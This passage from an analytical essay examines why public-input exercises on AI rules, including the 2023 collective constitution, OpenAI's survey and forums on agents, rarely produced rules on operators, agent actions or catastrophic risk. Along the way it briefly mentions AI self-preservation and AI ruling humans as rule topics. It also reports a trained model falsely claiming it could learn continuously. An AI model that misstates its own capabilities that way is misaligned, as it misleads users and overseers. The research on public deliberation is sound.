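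The proposal about task-based chatbots is close to an operator rule, and would cover the bank's assistant that declines a request for a bedtime story. Before any briefing, 60.8% of the American participants favored it, 21.1% opposed it, and only 8.9% said they didn't know. After the event, 67.5% favored it. In Spain, support rose from 52.1% to 62.4%, and comparison with the control group suggests that the event had a real effect there.

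Most people, it seems, could form a view on at least the simple version of the problem once someone put it to them. This counts against the claim that the public can't understand operator rules, though the wording left out the hard part. It didn't explain that a business sets the chatbot's task, or ask what should happen when the user, the business and the AI company want different things. The setting also mattered. When the proposal was about a chatbot with an entertaining personality, 23.5% of the Americans didn't know what to say before the event, and 12.9% still didn't afterwards.

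The forum provides less evidence about whether informed people would think of new rules, because participants rated proposals that the organizers had written. The organizers came closest to an open question when they asked what messages participants had for technology companies. In Chang and colleagues' summary, people stressed privacy, data security and openness about how companies use data. Catastrophic risk evidently did not become a leading concern after a weekend of learning about chatbots, but the briefing was about how chatbots should engage with users, not about such risks.

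### A deliberation on a different kind of AI

In October 2025, Stanford held a national deliberative poll on Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not the generative AI behind chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed consumers' rights and AI at work, in healthcare and in housing.

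The lab's summary does not report whether participants changed their opinions. The event matters here mainly because participants also discussed the legal responsibilities of "developers", the companies that make such systems, and "deployers", the businesses that use them. An operator rule depends on nearly the same distinction, although it concerns whose instructions a model should follow rather than who is legally responsible. The organizers evidently thought that ordinary people could discuss the distinction after a briefing.

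Small groups make effects harder to detect at such an event. With 202 people, the margin of error on a percentage near 50% is about seven points, and with 52 it is about fourteen. Comparing changes between two groups adds uncertainty. Effects as modest as those common in Meta's forum could easily go unnoticed among the Colorado participants.

### What the experts left out and laypeople put in

Anthropic's staff had the technical background, but their 2023 list also lacks rules on operators and on what an AI may do, so technical knowledge alone did not produce those rules. The list does include a principle against implying that the AI can act.

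The people who wrote that principle had clearly thought about an AI acting in the world. They knew enough to write a rule about permission or side effects but didn't need one, because the chatbot couldn't act. Writing such a rule may require technical knowledge, but people also need a reason to write it. So a lack of expertise can't explain the omission of operators and actions on its own, at least for 2023.

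This explanation works better for the mechanisms of frontier risk. The traits that appear only on Anthropic's list, such as self-preservation, come from a specialist literature, and few participants would probably have thought of them unaided. But people who work at an AI company that talks a lot about safety probably care more about these dangers as well as knowing more about them, so comparing their list with the participants' doesn't isolate the effect of technical knowledge.

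Participants could express safety aims without specialist vocabulary. Huang and colleagues reproduce original statements such as "AI should never control humans" and "The AI should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans". They also reproduce one statement that AI should be clear in its intentions and another that it should always identify itself as an AI and not try to deceive. The word "ambition" concerns what the AI wants as well as what it does, so at least one layperson had begun to think about an AI's motives. They didn't go on to ask which motives would follow from an otherwise harmless goal.

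### From a plain aim to a usable rule

A supporter of the expertise account can reply that "AI should never control humans" expresses a wish and is too vague for a company to train a model on. It's unclear, for example, whether a navigation app controls a driver by choosing the route, or whether an assistant that schedules a team's meetings controls the people who attend. A usable rule has to settle such cases and specify what happens when it conflicts with another rule.

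Turning an aim into a precise rule takes considerable work. Most people could state the basic aim of the Colorado law that participants discussed in 2025, that a computer shouldn't wrongly deny someone a job or a home. The legislature has since rewritten that law as *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, which starts with definitions. Its definition of "adverse outcome" covers decisions that deny, end, revoke or materially restrict a person's access to an opportunity or service, as well as decisions about eligibility, selection and compensation. A rule about AI agents spending money would need similar care. For instance, someone would have to decide whether permission to book a hotel includes permission to pay a cancellation fee.

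But difficulty with drafting can't explain what was missing in 2023, because the organizers did the rewording themselves. "An AI shouldn't spend my money without asking" would have been as acceptable in form as "AI should be respectful". The experts' principles also weren't always more precise. Asking which response is "less existentially risky for the human race" gives a model little more guidance than telling it not to eradicate people.

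Other exercises have divided the work explicitly. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn points of public agreement into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then refined the draft before a final vote. In such a process, a person only needs to state an aim and recognize whether a clause serves it.

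Returning the draft to the public matters because drafting settles questions that the original aim left open. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. Nearly everyone might want an assistant to ask before spending money, but only some would exempt a five-dollar subscription renewal. An expert who writes that exemption into the rule makes the choice for the public, unless people get to see the draft.

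## The case that chatbot prompts kept the issues out of view

Suppose an organizer shows someone four chatbot replies to a question about universal basic income and asks which is best and why. The person might say that a good reply gives both sides or cites evidence. They have no reason to mention that an AI should ask before deleting someone's files, even if they strongly believe it. According to the prompt explanation, the public exercises worked this way throughout.

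"Prompt" here covers the question, any examples that come with it, and the cases people judge. Each can narrow the answers. The question's wording suggests what is in scope, so someone invited to pick rules for a chatbot may not mention AI running a power grid because it seems off topic. Examples bring some subjects to mind but not others. Cases are the most restrictive, because people can judge only what a case contains, whereas someone given examples can still write a rule on another subject.

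### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's collective alignment survey is the clearest example of how the cases shown to participants can limit their answers. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and required them to read English. It didn't ask them to read the Model Spec. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts from an imaginary user, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. They also rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply, from −10 for "avoid this" to 10 for "do this", and could add their own.

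*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which presents the criteria as a public dataset, says the researchers based the synthetic prompts on 12 named parts of the February 2025 Model Spec. They picked parts that people could plausibly regard as subjective. The table groups the 12 by subject.

| Subject | Parts of the Model Spec behind the prompts |
|---|---|
| Balance | "Uphold fairness"; "Assume an objective point of view"; "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" |
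| Honesty and competence | "Express uncertainty"; "Highlight possible misalignments"; "Avoid overstepping"; "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" |
| Manner | "Be empathetic"; "Refuse neutrally and succinctly" |
| Limits on content | "Stay in bounds"; "Don't respond with erotica or gore"; "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" |

The Chain of Command is not among them, although it was already in the February version that OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced. So OpenAI could have asked about an operator-hierarchy rule but chose cases from other parts of the document. It had not yet published the two agentic principles, which followed in September.

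"Stay in bounds" is harder to place because it is a whole section of the Model Spec. OpenAI intended it to cover every reason a model might refuse a request, and cites detailed bomb-making instructions as something a model should never provide. A prompt based on this section could therefore have concerned a mass-casualty weapon. But OpenAI was looking for cases in which the ideal reply is a matter of opinion. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a stranger grow plague bacteria, so that case would be a poor way to study people's values. Choosing cases for their subjectivity tends to exclude rules that a company considers beyond dispute, including most frontier-risk provisions.

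Hitzig and colleagues print five of the prompts as examples. One user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and another asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. A manager wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued, and a parent wants help talking to a child about their beliefs on being gay. The fifth user wants to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. None of the five involves a catastrophe, a business with its own instructions, or an AI using a tool. But the researchers chose them from nearly a thousand prompts to illustrate the method, so the dataset could still include a prompt about weapons.

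The adoption prompt comes closest to the missing subjects because it is a request for help with a serious crime. Its final criteria include giving no step-by-step instructions for forgery, explaining the penalties, and not treating bribery as an acceptable shortcut. The process produced rules about misuse for this case, and presumably would have done the same for a more dangerous crime.

The format of the cases also restricted what people could judge. As OpenAI describes it, participants saw a user's prompt and four replies. To judge an operator rule, they would also need to see the business's instructions. Without them, a bank's assistant that won't tell a bedtime story looks unhelpful. Actions raise a similar problem, because the replies show what an assistant wrote but not which emails it deleted. An organizer could easily fix the first problem by printing the bank's instructions above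 the conversation, and the second by writing four replies that each report a different action.

### Nine thousand criteria, each tied to a prompt

Participants in OpenAI's survey wrote far more than those in the 2023 exercise. After cleaning, Hitzig and colleagues' dataset contains 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each. If six criteria per prompt were ready-made, participants wrote about nine per prompt, or roughly 9,000 in total, about eight times the number of statements people contributed in 2023.

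The larger number didn't widen the range of subjects, because each criterion described a good reply to one particular prompt. The researchers also used language models to discard criteria that were largely irrelevant to the prompt. If someone had responded to the question about basic income by writing that an AI should never copy itself, that criterion would probably have been discarded. Unusual ideas also couldn't spread between participants, as they could on Polis, because only the person who wrote a criterion saw and rated it.

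To compare participants' views with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same four replies according to the document. OpenAI's main result was that participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. This figure covers only the cases OpenAI selected. It doesn't show 80% support for the whole Model Spec, which includes rules that no case tested. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These disputes are real, but they are also the kind that prompts about contested speech would turn up.

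OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback. It also notes that people judged each behavior in isolation, so they might, for instance, have rated a reply containing erotica without thinking about children's safety. Hitzig and colleagues add that the ready-made criteria may have anchored people's answers.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Some clarified ambiguous wording where people wanted what the document already intended, and others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not check the final proposals with participants. The higher a rule's authority, the less likely OpenAI was to change it in response to public input, especially at the platform level, which was then the highest. So even a participant who found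 a way to comment on a rule about catastrophic harm would have had little chance of changing it.

OpenAI's own staff raised large-scale risks during the internal review, when they considered dangers that the survey data couldn't show, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow manipulation on a mass scale. Although the agentic principles appeared only sixteen days after the survey, they also had a separate origin, the release of ChatGPT Agent.

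### What happens when a question gets wider

OpenAI did not run a second version of its survey with different cases, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed. Experiments on other subjects give some idea of how large such effects can be. Since the 1930s, pollsters have asked Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country today. In 2009 hardly anyone named the environment. In *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested whether that was because Americans didn't care about it or because the question was about the country and the present.

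In September 2009, 906 American adults each answered one of four versions of the question, assigned at random. The first used the traditional wording, the second asked about the world instead of the country, and the third asked about the world in the future. The fourth asked for the most serious problem the world will face in the future if nobody does anything to stop it. The table shows the first problem each person mentioned.

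| Problem named first | Country, today | World, today | World, future | World, future, if nothing is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy or unemployment | 49% | 32% | 21% | 10% |
| Global warming or the environment | 1% | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| Terrorism | 2% | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0% | 1% | 3% | 2% |

None of the versions mentioned the environment or offered a list. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, so the groups should have cared about the environment about equally, yet it went from almost no mentions under one wording to the most common answer under another. Yeager and colleagues found much the same in a telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November, where the share naming the environment rose from 2% with the narrowest version to 21% with the widest. In a third experiment, online, it rose from 1% to 21%. When they changed only "important" to "serious" in the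 traditional question in that experiment, the share stayed at 1%.

People asked about the world's future might name some future problem whether or not they care about it. The telephone survey allows a partial check, because respondents also said how much effort the federal government should put into such problems. Among those who wanted a lot or a great deal of effort, 24% put global warming or the environment first, compared with 11% of those who wanted less. This suggests that many of the people who gave that answer did care about the problem.

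"What rules should our chatbot follow?" resembles the narrow version of the question. It is about one product as people use it today. If a random half of the 2023 participants had been asked about the worst things AI could do in the next twenty years, their rules might have looked quite different. That possibility makes the few mentions of frontier risk weaker evidence that participants were unconcerned about it.

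The last two rows of the table suggest that widening the question has limited effect, though. It brought out more answers about terrorism, but nuclear weapons never got past 3%, even when people were asked about the most serious future danger to the world. A wider question helps people mention what they already have in mind, so it would probably produce more rules about AI taking over than the 2023 exercise did. It would do much less to produce rules about operators, since few people know that a business's instructions can conflict with their own.

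People may choose an answer from a list that they would not give to an open question. In an experiment that the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe, people said what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When a list included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave that answer when they had to come up with their own. Most of those who chose it from the list evidently would not have thought of it, or would have said something that the researchers counted under another heading. Either figure could misstate the true level of concern, because people may forget to mention something they care about when the question is open, or choose a phrase from a list because it sounds good.

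There is also evidence in favor of open questions. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone answers them, and that the few who skip one seem to lack interest in that particular question rather than the ability to answer. This is evidence against critics' worry that open questions measure how articulate people are. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) tested experimentally whether open answers reflect people's important concerns and found that, on balance, they do.

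These findings are compatible with those of Yeager and colleagues. A person can sincerely name the country's biggest problem today and leave out a worldwide problem that worries them more. Similarly, the public's 2023 list is probably a fair record of what participants wanted from a chatbot's replies. Geer's results give no reason to think that participants would have written the same rules if asked about AI agents.

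### The seed statements of 2023

People could write about anything in the 2023 exercise, so its examples could matter more than its cases. Huang and colleagues began with 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own list. They tagged candidate statements by type, such as promoting good behavior, concerning rights, or potentially controversial, and aimed for a fairly even spread across types.

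Three of the organizers' 21 statements carried a tag for existential risk: that the AI shouldn't harm the user or anyone else, that it should be obedient to the user, and that it shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity. Participants also added statements about AI ruling people, so the question about chatbots didn't rule out catastrophic danger as a subject.

The seed statements may still have influenced how specific people were. The one about threatening humanity describes an outcome, and none mentions a weapon, an AI that copies itself, or one that resists being switched off. The public's principles on the subject are equally general. Participants may have matched the examples' level of detail, or they may think about the danger in general terms anyway, and the list of principles is consistent with both explanations.

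The seed statement about obedience comes closest to an operator rule, since it concerns whose instructions count. But it mentions only the user, so it wouldn't suggest to participants that a business might also be giving the AI instructions. It didn't reach the final list, so showing people a statement was not enough to get it adopted. Some participants may have rejected it because they could imagine users with bad intentions. Those participants were close to asking who else the AI should listen to, but no other seed led them to that question.

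None of the 21 seeds mentions a business, a purchase, an account or a tool, or addresses what happens when an AI can act on a person's behalf. The closest to a use outside conversation is a call for the AI to correct historical injustices "in its decision-making algorithms". Most of the others concern what the AI says, how it treats people, or which values it favors, with a good deal on political balance.

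### How much the seeds mattered

Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have materially affected the result, because there were 275 statements after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. This is reasonable for participants who arrived late. If Polis had drawn statements at random from the full pool, a late participant would have seen about two seeds in their first 30 votes, and would have had a somewhat less than 30% chance of seeing any of the three tagged for existential risk.

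At first the pool held only the 21 seed statements, and the voting rule required the first participants to go through all of them before adding their own. If the pool then grew at a steady rate, seeds made up at least half of it for roughly the first 80 participants. Later participants read what these people had written, so an early emphasis could persist long after the seeds had become a small part of the pool.

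The pilots also suggest that seeds matter, because when the organizers provided none, participants were often confused and proposed statements that were out of scope. Huang and colleagues conclude that clear examples helped people write useful statements. But if examples can keep people within scope, they also affect which subjects people write about. The two claims are consistent only if the seeds taught people what kind of statement to write without favoring particular opinions. That may be true, and it would be reassuring about political bias, but not about the missing rules, because those depend on what people took the scope to be.

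At least nine of the 75 principles (12%) repeat or incorporate a seed, including those on helpfulness, torture, human rights, and providing information only with high confidence. The organizers did not run the exercise with different seeds, so there is no measure of how much the other 88% depended on the seeds.

### Subjects that needed no seed

The public's list goes well beyond the seeds, so the seeds were not the main limit on what people wrote. No seed mentions disability, yet participants wrote three separate statements about it, which Huang and colleagues merged into one principle. Participants also came up with rules on privacy, creativity, mental health, asking for clarification, and resisting tricks. The lack of a seed therefore can't by itself explain why a subject is missing.

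All of these additions concern things a user can encounter while talking to a chatbot. A blind person notices whether a chatbot works with a screen reader, and anyone can notice when it misunderstands a question. Participants easily went beyond the seeds but mostly kept to what happens in a conversation, which suggests that the question narrowed the list more than the seeds did. The main exception is AI ruling or controlling humans, a danger people know from films and had just seen hinted at in a seed. A focus on conversation would also explain why Anthropic's staff, writing for the same kind of chatbot, left out operators and actions.

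For 2023, however, it is hard to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the technology. Few participants had seen an AI agent, so even a question about agents might have drawn answers with little substance. This problem does not arise for operators in OpenAI's survey. By February 2025 OpenAI had a written rule on whose instructions prevail, and businesses were already building products on its models. OpenAI could have described such a product to participants and asked them whose instructions the model should follow.

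## What moderation, vote thresholds and redrafting removed

A rule can be missing from the public's 2023 list even though a participant wrote it. After a rule was submitted, moderators had to keep it, enough people in both opinion groups had to agree with it, and merging and rewording had to preserve its meaning. The three accounts mainly explain why people didn't write certain rules, so a rule that was written but later removed can look like evidence for any of them.

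Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. Fewer than half of those scored high enough in the vote. The organizers stopped selecting statements once they had 95 distinct ideas, which they combined into the 75 principles.

### What the moderators took out

CIP moderated the exercise alone, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic beforehand. According to Huang and colleagues, it removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased, technically infeasible, or about a product's capabilities rather than values. The moderators reworded statements instead of deleting them when they could. For example, they expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

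Moderation removed 852 statements, about three quarters of the total. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Taiwanese consultation on Uber that kept 98 of nearly 200 statements, at a time when Polis's developers advised stricter moderation than they do now. The 2023 participants came from a survey panel and may have submitted more nonsense. Huang and colleagues don't report how many statements were removed under each criterion, so it is unclear how many of the 852 were usable rules.

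Moderators removed at least one proposed rule about action. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not report anything. The final list has no rule on what an AI may do in the world, although a participant had proposed one.

The moderators' reason made sense in 2023. Training a chatbot on that rule might have produced one that falsely claimed to have called the police. A similar problem arose with principle 63, on learning from mistakes, which got through moderation. When the organizers asked the model trained on the public's list whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and went on to describe continuous learning. The model trained on Anthropic's list said it could not learn from new experiences.

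That reason no longer holds for an agent that can send such a report by email. It is hard to say whether the agent should, because it might misread a joke or a crime novel. OpenAI's two agentic principles also restrict what a model does, whereas this participant wanted the AI to do more. The example therefore shows that someone thought about AI acting in the world, but not that people wanted rules on permission or side effects.

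The moderators also removed a statement that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI, and that its makers should set it up to limit illegal uses. This too was a poor fit for the training method, because a chatbot's replies can't control who opens an account. But the statement was about misuse, which its author saw partly as a question of access. It is a small piece of evidence that some people worry about dangerous uses but want the company to address them, rather than relying on how the chatbot responds.

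These removals weaken one argument for the prompt account, which is that the final list mostly covers what happens in a conversation, as you would expect if asking about a chatbot had shaped the answers. The moderators removed rules that a chatbot couldn't follow through its replies, so the list would have kept to conversation even if participants had often proposed rules about other things. The few published examples don't show how often they did.

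The number of people who raise a subject unprompted is important evidence of what people care about most, so removing duplicates could make the priorities account look stronger than it is. Suppose 40 people wrote that AI should not take over, and the moderators kept two versions. The list would look the same as if only two people had raised the subject. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates to avoid giving an idea extra weight because some people had not seen earlier versions of it. They also considered keeping the duplicates, which in some sense would have preserved majority opinion better, and they aren't sure they made the right choice.

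### Agreement in both groups

Polis places participants with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map and divides them into opinion groups. It found two groups in 2023. The organizers then scored each statement by group-aware consensus:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The score multiplies each group's estimated probability (P) of agreeing with a statement, so a statement that one group likes and the other rejects scores low, however large the first group is. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a later framework that uses the same score so that 51% of people can't simply overrule the other 49%.

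The table applies the score to some invented votes, using plain percentages. The effective cut-off was 0.723.

| Votes | Score | Above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| 86% of each group agree | 0.74 | Yes |
| 85% of each group agree | 0.7225 | No |
| 80% of each group agree, 20% pass, nobody disagrees | 0.64 | No |
| 95% of group A and 70% of group B agree | 0.665 | No |

If group A had 700 members and group B had 300, overall agreement in the last row would be 87.5%, higher than in the first row. The statement would still fail, because nearly a third of group B did not agree.

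The cut-off of about 85% agreement came from matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's list, not from an advance decision that this much agreement was enough. The organizers matched the number partly to make the two lists comparable, and partly because they thought training was more likely to work on a list of familiar length. If Anthropic's list had been longer, they would have included more of the public's statements.

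The median statement scored 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% agreement in each group, so it missed the cut-off. A rule could therefore be left out despite overwhelming support, and someone comparing the final lists could easily mistake its absence for indifference. The seed statement about obeying the user may have been left out this way. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving higher-scoring ones more influence in training.

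The method partly determines the groups. *Polis* describes a search for between two and five groups, and *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, points out that a search starting at two can't select a single group, so even a public that mostly agrees is split. The groups reflect the statements that divided people most, yet each group has equal weight in scoring every statement, including a rule about operators unrelated to that division.

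### When "unsure" counts as "no"

The third voting option was "Pass / Unsure". Small and colleagues estimate the probability of agreement in each group as:

P(agree) = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

A pass counts toward the total votes but not the agree votes, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. In the table's third row, nobody disagrees with the statement, and leaving out the passes would raise its score from 0.64 to nearly 1.

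This is a particular problem for unfamiliar rules. Suppose that in each group 60% agree that a chatbot should follow a business's instructions over a customer's, 5% disagree, and 35% pass because they don't know what the question is about. The score is 0.36, so the rule would fail even though people with an opinion favored it by twelve to one. Its absence would seem to support the priorities account, as if people had considered the rule and didn't much want it, when many lacked the background to judge it.

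In Meta's forum, 67.5% of American participants ended up in favor of a similar rule, which would keep a task-based chatbot to its task. If two groups had each agreed at that rate, the score would have been about 0.46, well below the 2023 cut-off. The comparison is rough because Meta's participants used a scale from 0 to 10, and some who chose the midpoint might have clicked "agree" on Polis. Still, a rule that a clear majority of informed people support can fall far short of this threshold.

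According to the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, the added 1 and 2 in the formula set the estimate to one half when there are no votes and pull it toward one half when there are few. If four people in each group vote and all agree, each estimate is 5/6 and the score is 0.69, which is below the threshold. With five people in each group, the score is 0.73, which passes.

Most statements in 2023 probably had many more votes than that. The 38,252 votes on 275 statements average about 139 per statement, or 70 per group if the groups were equal. With that many votes, the adjustment matters only near the cut-off. If 60 of 70 people in each group agree, the score is 0.735 using plain percentages but 0.718 using the adjusted formula, which just misses the cut-off. Late statements had less time to collect votes, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that earlier ones get more.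 This may have disadvantaged participants who noticed a gap only after the others had written their rules.

Passes also affect how many people see a statement. Polis picks the next statement at random but favors some over others, and in the published formula the weight includes:

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass))]²

If other factors are equal, a statement with 80% agreement and 10% passes is nearly six times as likely to come up next as one with 50% agreement and 40% passes. This makes good use of participants' time, but fewer people see an unfamiliar idea and have the chance to write a better version of it. The released votes could show whether this happened to any statement about businesses or actions.

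### How merging changed the statements about AI and humans

After the vote, three people independently grouped similar statements and then agreed on combined versions. The organizers combined the statements for much the same reason they had removed duplicates, and because they wanted a list close in length and density to Anthropic's, which they knew worked in training.

The organizers put nine of the surviving statements in a category labeled "Humans > AI" and merged them into five. The table shows what happened to those about AI ruling, threatening or overriding people.

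| Original statements | After merging | Final principle |
|---|---|---|
| "AI should never control humans"; AI should not have "the ambition to rule or lead humans"; "AI should not rule human" | AI should never "control, rule or lead humans or try to do so" | 7: "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
| AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity (a seed); AI "should not wish to eradicate humans" | AI shouldn't threaten humanity "or act to eradicate humanity" | 24: "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity" |
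| "The AI must respect human autonomy" | Unchanged | 75: "most respects human autonomy" |

Editing removed references to what the AI wants from two of the original statements. "Ambition" first became "try to do so" and then disappeared, and "wish" became "act". These edits explain part of the difference between the final lists, in which laypeople seem to have considered only what a dangerous AI does, while experts also considered its motives. Comparing only the final lists would therefore overstate the evidence for the expertise account.

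None of the nine statements mentions an AI that copies itself or resists shutdown, so merging did not remove those ideas. Merging also only slightly reduced the share of statements about AI ruling, threatening or overriding people. The organizers' record of merged statements implies that there were roughly 110 before merging. Six of those, or about 5%, were on this subject, compared with three of the 75 final principles, or 4%. Merging also reduced the number of statements on other subjects, such as objectivity, which went from ten to four.

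### "Choose the response that..."

The organizers let people write in the form "The AI should not do X" because participants found it clearer. They then put each statement into the training template, changing as little else as they could. They considered an alternative asking for the response most consistent with the public's exact words. This would have required less editing, but it departed from a style they knew worked.

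The template turned prohibitions into matters of degree. "AI should never control humans" became a preference for the response "least likely" to do so. The original is closer to the hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, while the final wording makes the danger one consideration among 75. A reader might conclude that participants ranked the danger low, although the organizers introduced the change. But participants also wrote "never" about misinformation, so the word alone doesn't show that they wanted a special category of unbreakable rules.

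For a rule about actions, the template works only if the replies contain actions to compare. "Choose the response that asks before spending money" could separate a reply that says "I've booked the hotel" from one that asks "Shall I book it?" If neither reply involves a purchase, the principle can't be used to choose between them. The rule about reporting crimes was even harder to use, because a chatbot without tools could only pretend to follow it. Although the template was applied at the end of the process, it also affected the beginning, because the moderators were already removing statements that would not make suitable training principles.

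A chain of authority is even harder to fit into the template. The model that grades the replies can apply a rule that the business's instructions outrank the customer's only if the prompt contains both sets of instructions. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts for both lists and later called this "likely a mistake", because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. Even with suitable prompts, the template can express "follow the business over the customer" only as one more preference, so a participant could not make it override the rule about being "as helpful to the user as possible".

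## What people ask for when the question is about agents, risks or conflicting instructions

If the prompt account is right, people left out the missing rules because they were asked about chatbots, and they should ask for those rules once the question is about agents, catastrophic risk or conflicting instructions. The expertise account predicts that changing the question won't be enough unless someone also explains the subject. The priorities account predicts that people will give the missing rules little weight even after seeing them.

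Since 2023, organizers have asked the public about AI agents several times. They have asked less directly about catastrophic risk, and have hardly asked at all about whose instructions an AI should follow when instructions conflict.

### Agents that ask before acting

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in the first Industry-Wide Forum, a deliberative poll on AI agents. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or left them in control, for example by asking for their approval before finalizing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently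 wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

A requirement for approval before a final action is an agentic-action provision, a kind the 2023 list lacks. It may be stricter than OpenAI's version, which lets a user agree to a scope of autonomy implicitly. Under OpenAI's version, "book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon" might well cover the payment. An assistant that needs approval first would stop at the payment page.

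Neither summary gives percentages, compares opinions before and after the event, or mentions a control group, so they show roughly what participants thought by the end, but not how many agreed or whether the briefing changed their minds. In Meta's 2023 forum, the briefing usually changed opinions only modestly, so many participants may have already been wary of agents that spend money when they arrived. The approval safeguard may also have been an option the organizers offered rather than something participants suggested.

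The companies had an interest in the outcome. PayPal, for example, would benefit if people let agents make payments. Outsiders, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, but a balanced briefing doesn't determine which questions people are asked. According to Meta, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question prompts people to consider an agent that resists its owner, or one that takes orders from a business.

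People who had no briefing seem to want much the same safeguards. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports early findings from the sixth round of its recurring international consultation, Global Dialogues, which had more than a thousand participants. Around eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower. People also wanted agents to explain their reasoning and make mistakes easy to undo, which resembles OpenAI's preference for reversible actions. The post mentions no briefing, and participants had little experience to draw on, since almost none had let an AI handle money.

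The eight-in-ten figure is also some evidence about priorities, because the question asked people to trade speed for control, and most said they would. But they were only imagining the wait, and someone who has approved forty small purchases in a week may feel differently about approving another. The figure also combines different high-stakes settings: handling money, suggesting medical actions and organizing family logistics. A medical suggestion is a reply rather than an action, and a mix-up over a school pickup is easier to fix than a mistaken bank transfer. Because one figure covers all of these, it can't show when people would want an agent to stop asking.

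Some of what people wanted doesn't belong in a model's rules. Among those who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes an error. Three-quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI were very important. A company provides both through its staff and terms of service, so someone who cares a lot about agents' mistakes might still propose no rule for the model.

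The two exercises agree, but this is less surprising because the same organizations helped shape both sets of questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that the organization developed its round in close partnership with the forum. The round concentrated on trust and trade-offs, and the organization then passed its findings to the forum. It also helped vet the forum's briefing materials.

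Asking the public about agents doesn't guarantee that they will propose rules for agents' actions. In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held a forum on agents with nearly 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and 1,033 people in control groups. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* gives the main findings: people supported agents that remember past conversations, adapt to a user's culture or region, and respond to emotional cues, and they consistently favored transparency and user control.

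Most of that would fit in a list of rules for a chatbot. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one result closer to action, which is that participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously if the agents weren't open about it. But an agent can be open about a purchase that nobody approved. The organizers asked about agents in both 2024 and 2025, and participants' answers shifted to approval when the questions shifted to what agents should be used for. The prompt account would predict this, although India was the only country in both forums.

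Examples of people raising the matter unprompted are harder to find. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) comes closest, because it analyzes preferences that people described in their own words. It reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users, partly because they wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". It connects this to earlier research in which people preferred algorithms that advise over algorithms that act.

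These respondents objected to persuasion, and an AI that gives neutral advice could still empty a bank account without asking. But they objected because they thought the person should decide, which is also the reason to want approval before a payment. Many of them would probably apply the same reasoning to an AI's actions if asked.

These results fit poorly with the simple version of the priorities account, that people don't much care what an AI does on their behalf, and with the idea that people can't judge a permission rule without training. It is still unclear whether people would write such a rule themselves, because the organizers had already introduced the idea in the exercises about agents.

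### Safety as a budget item

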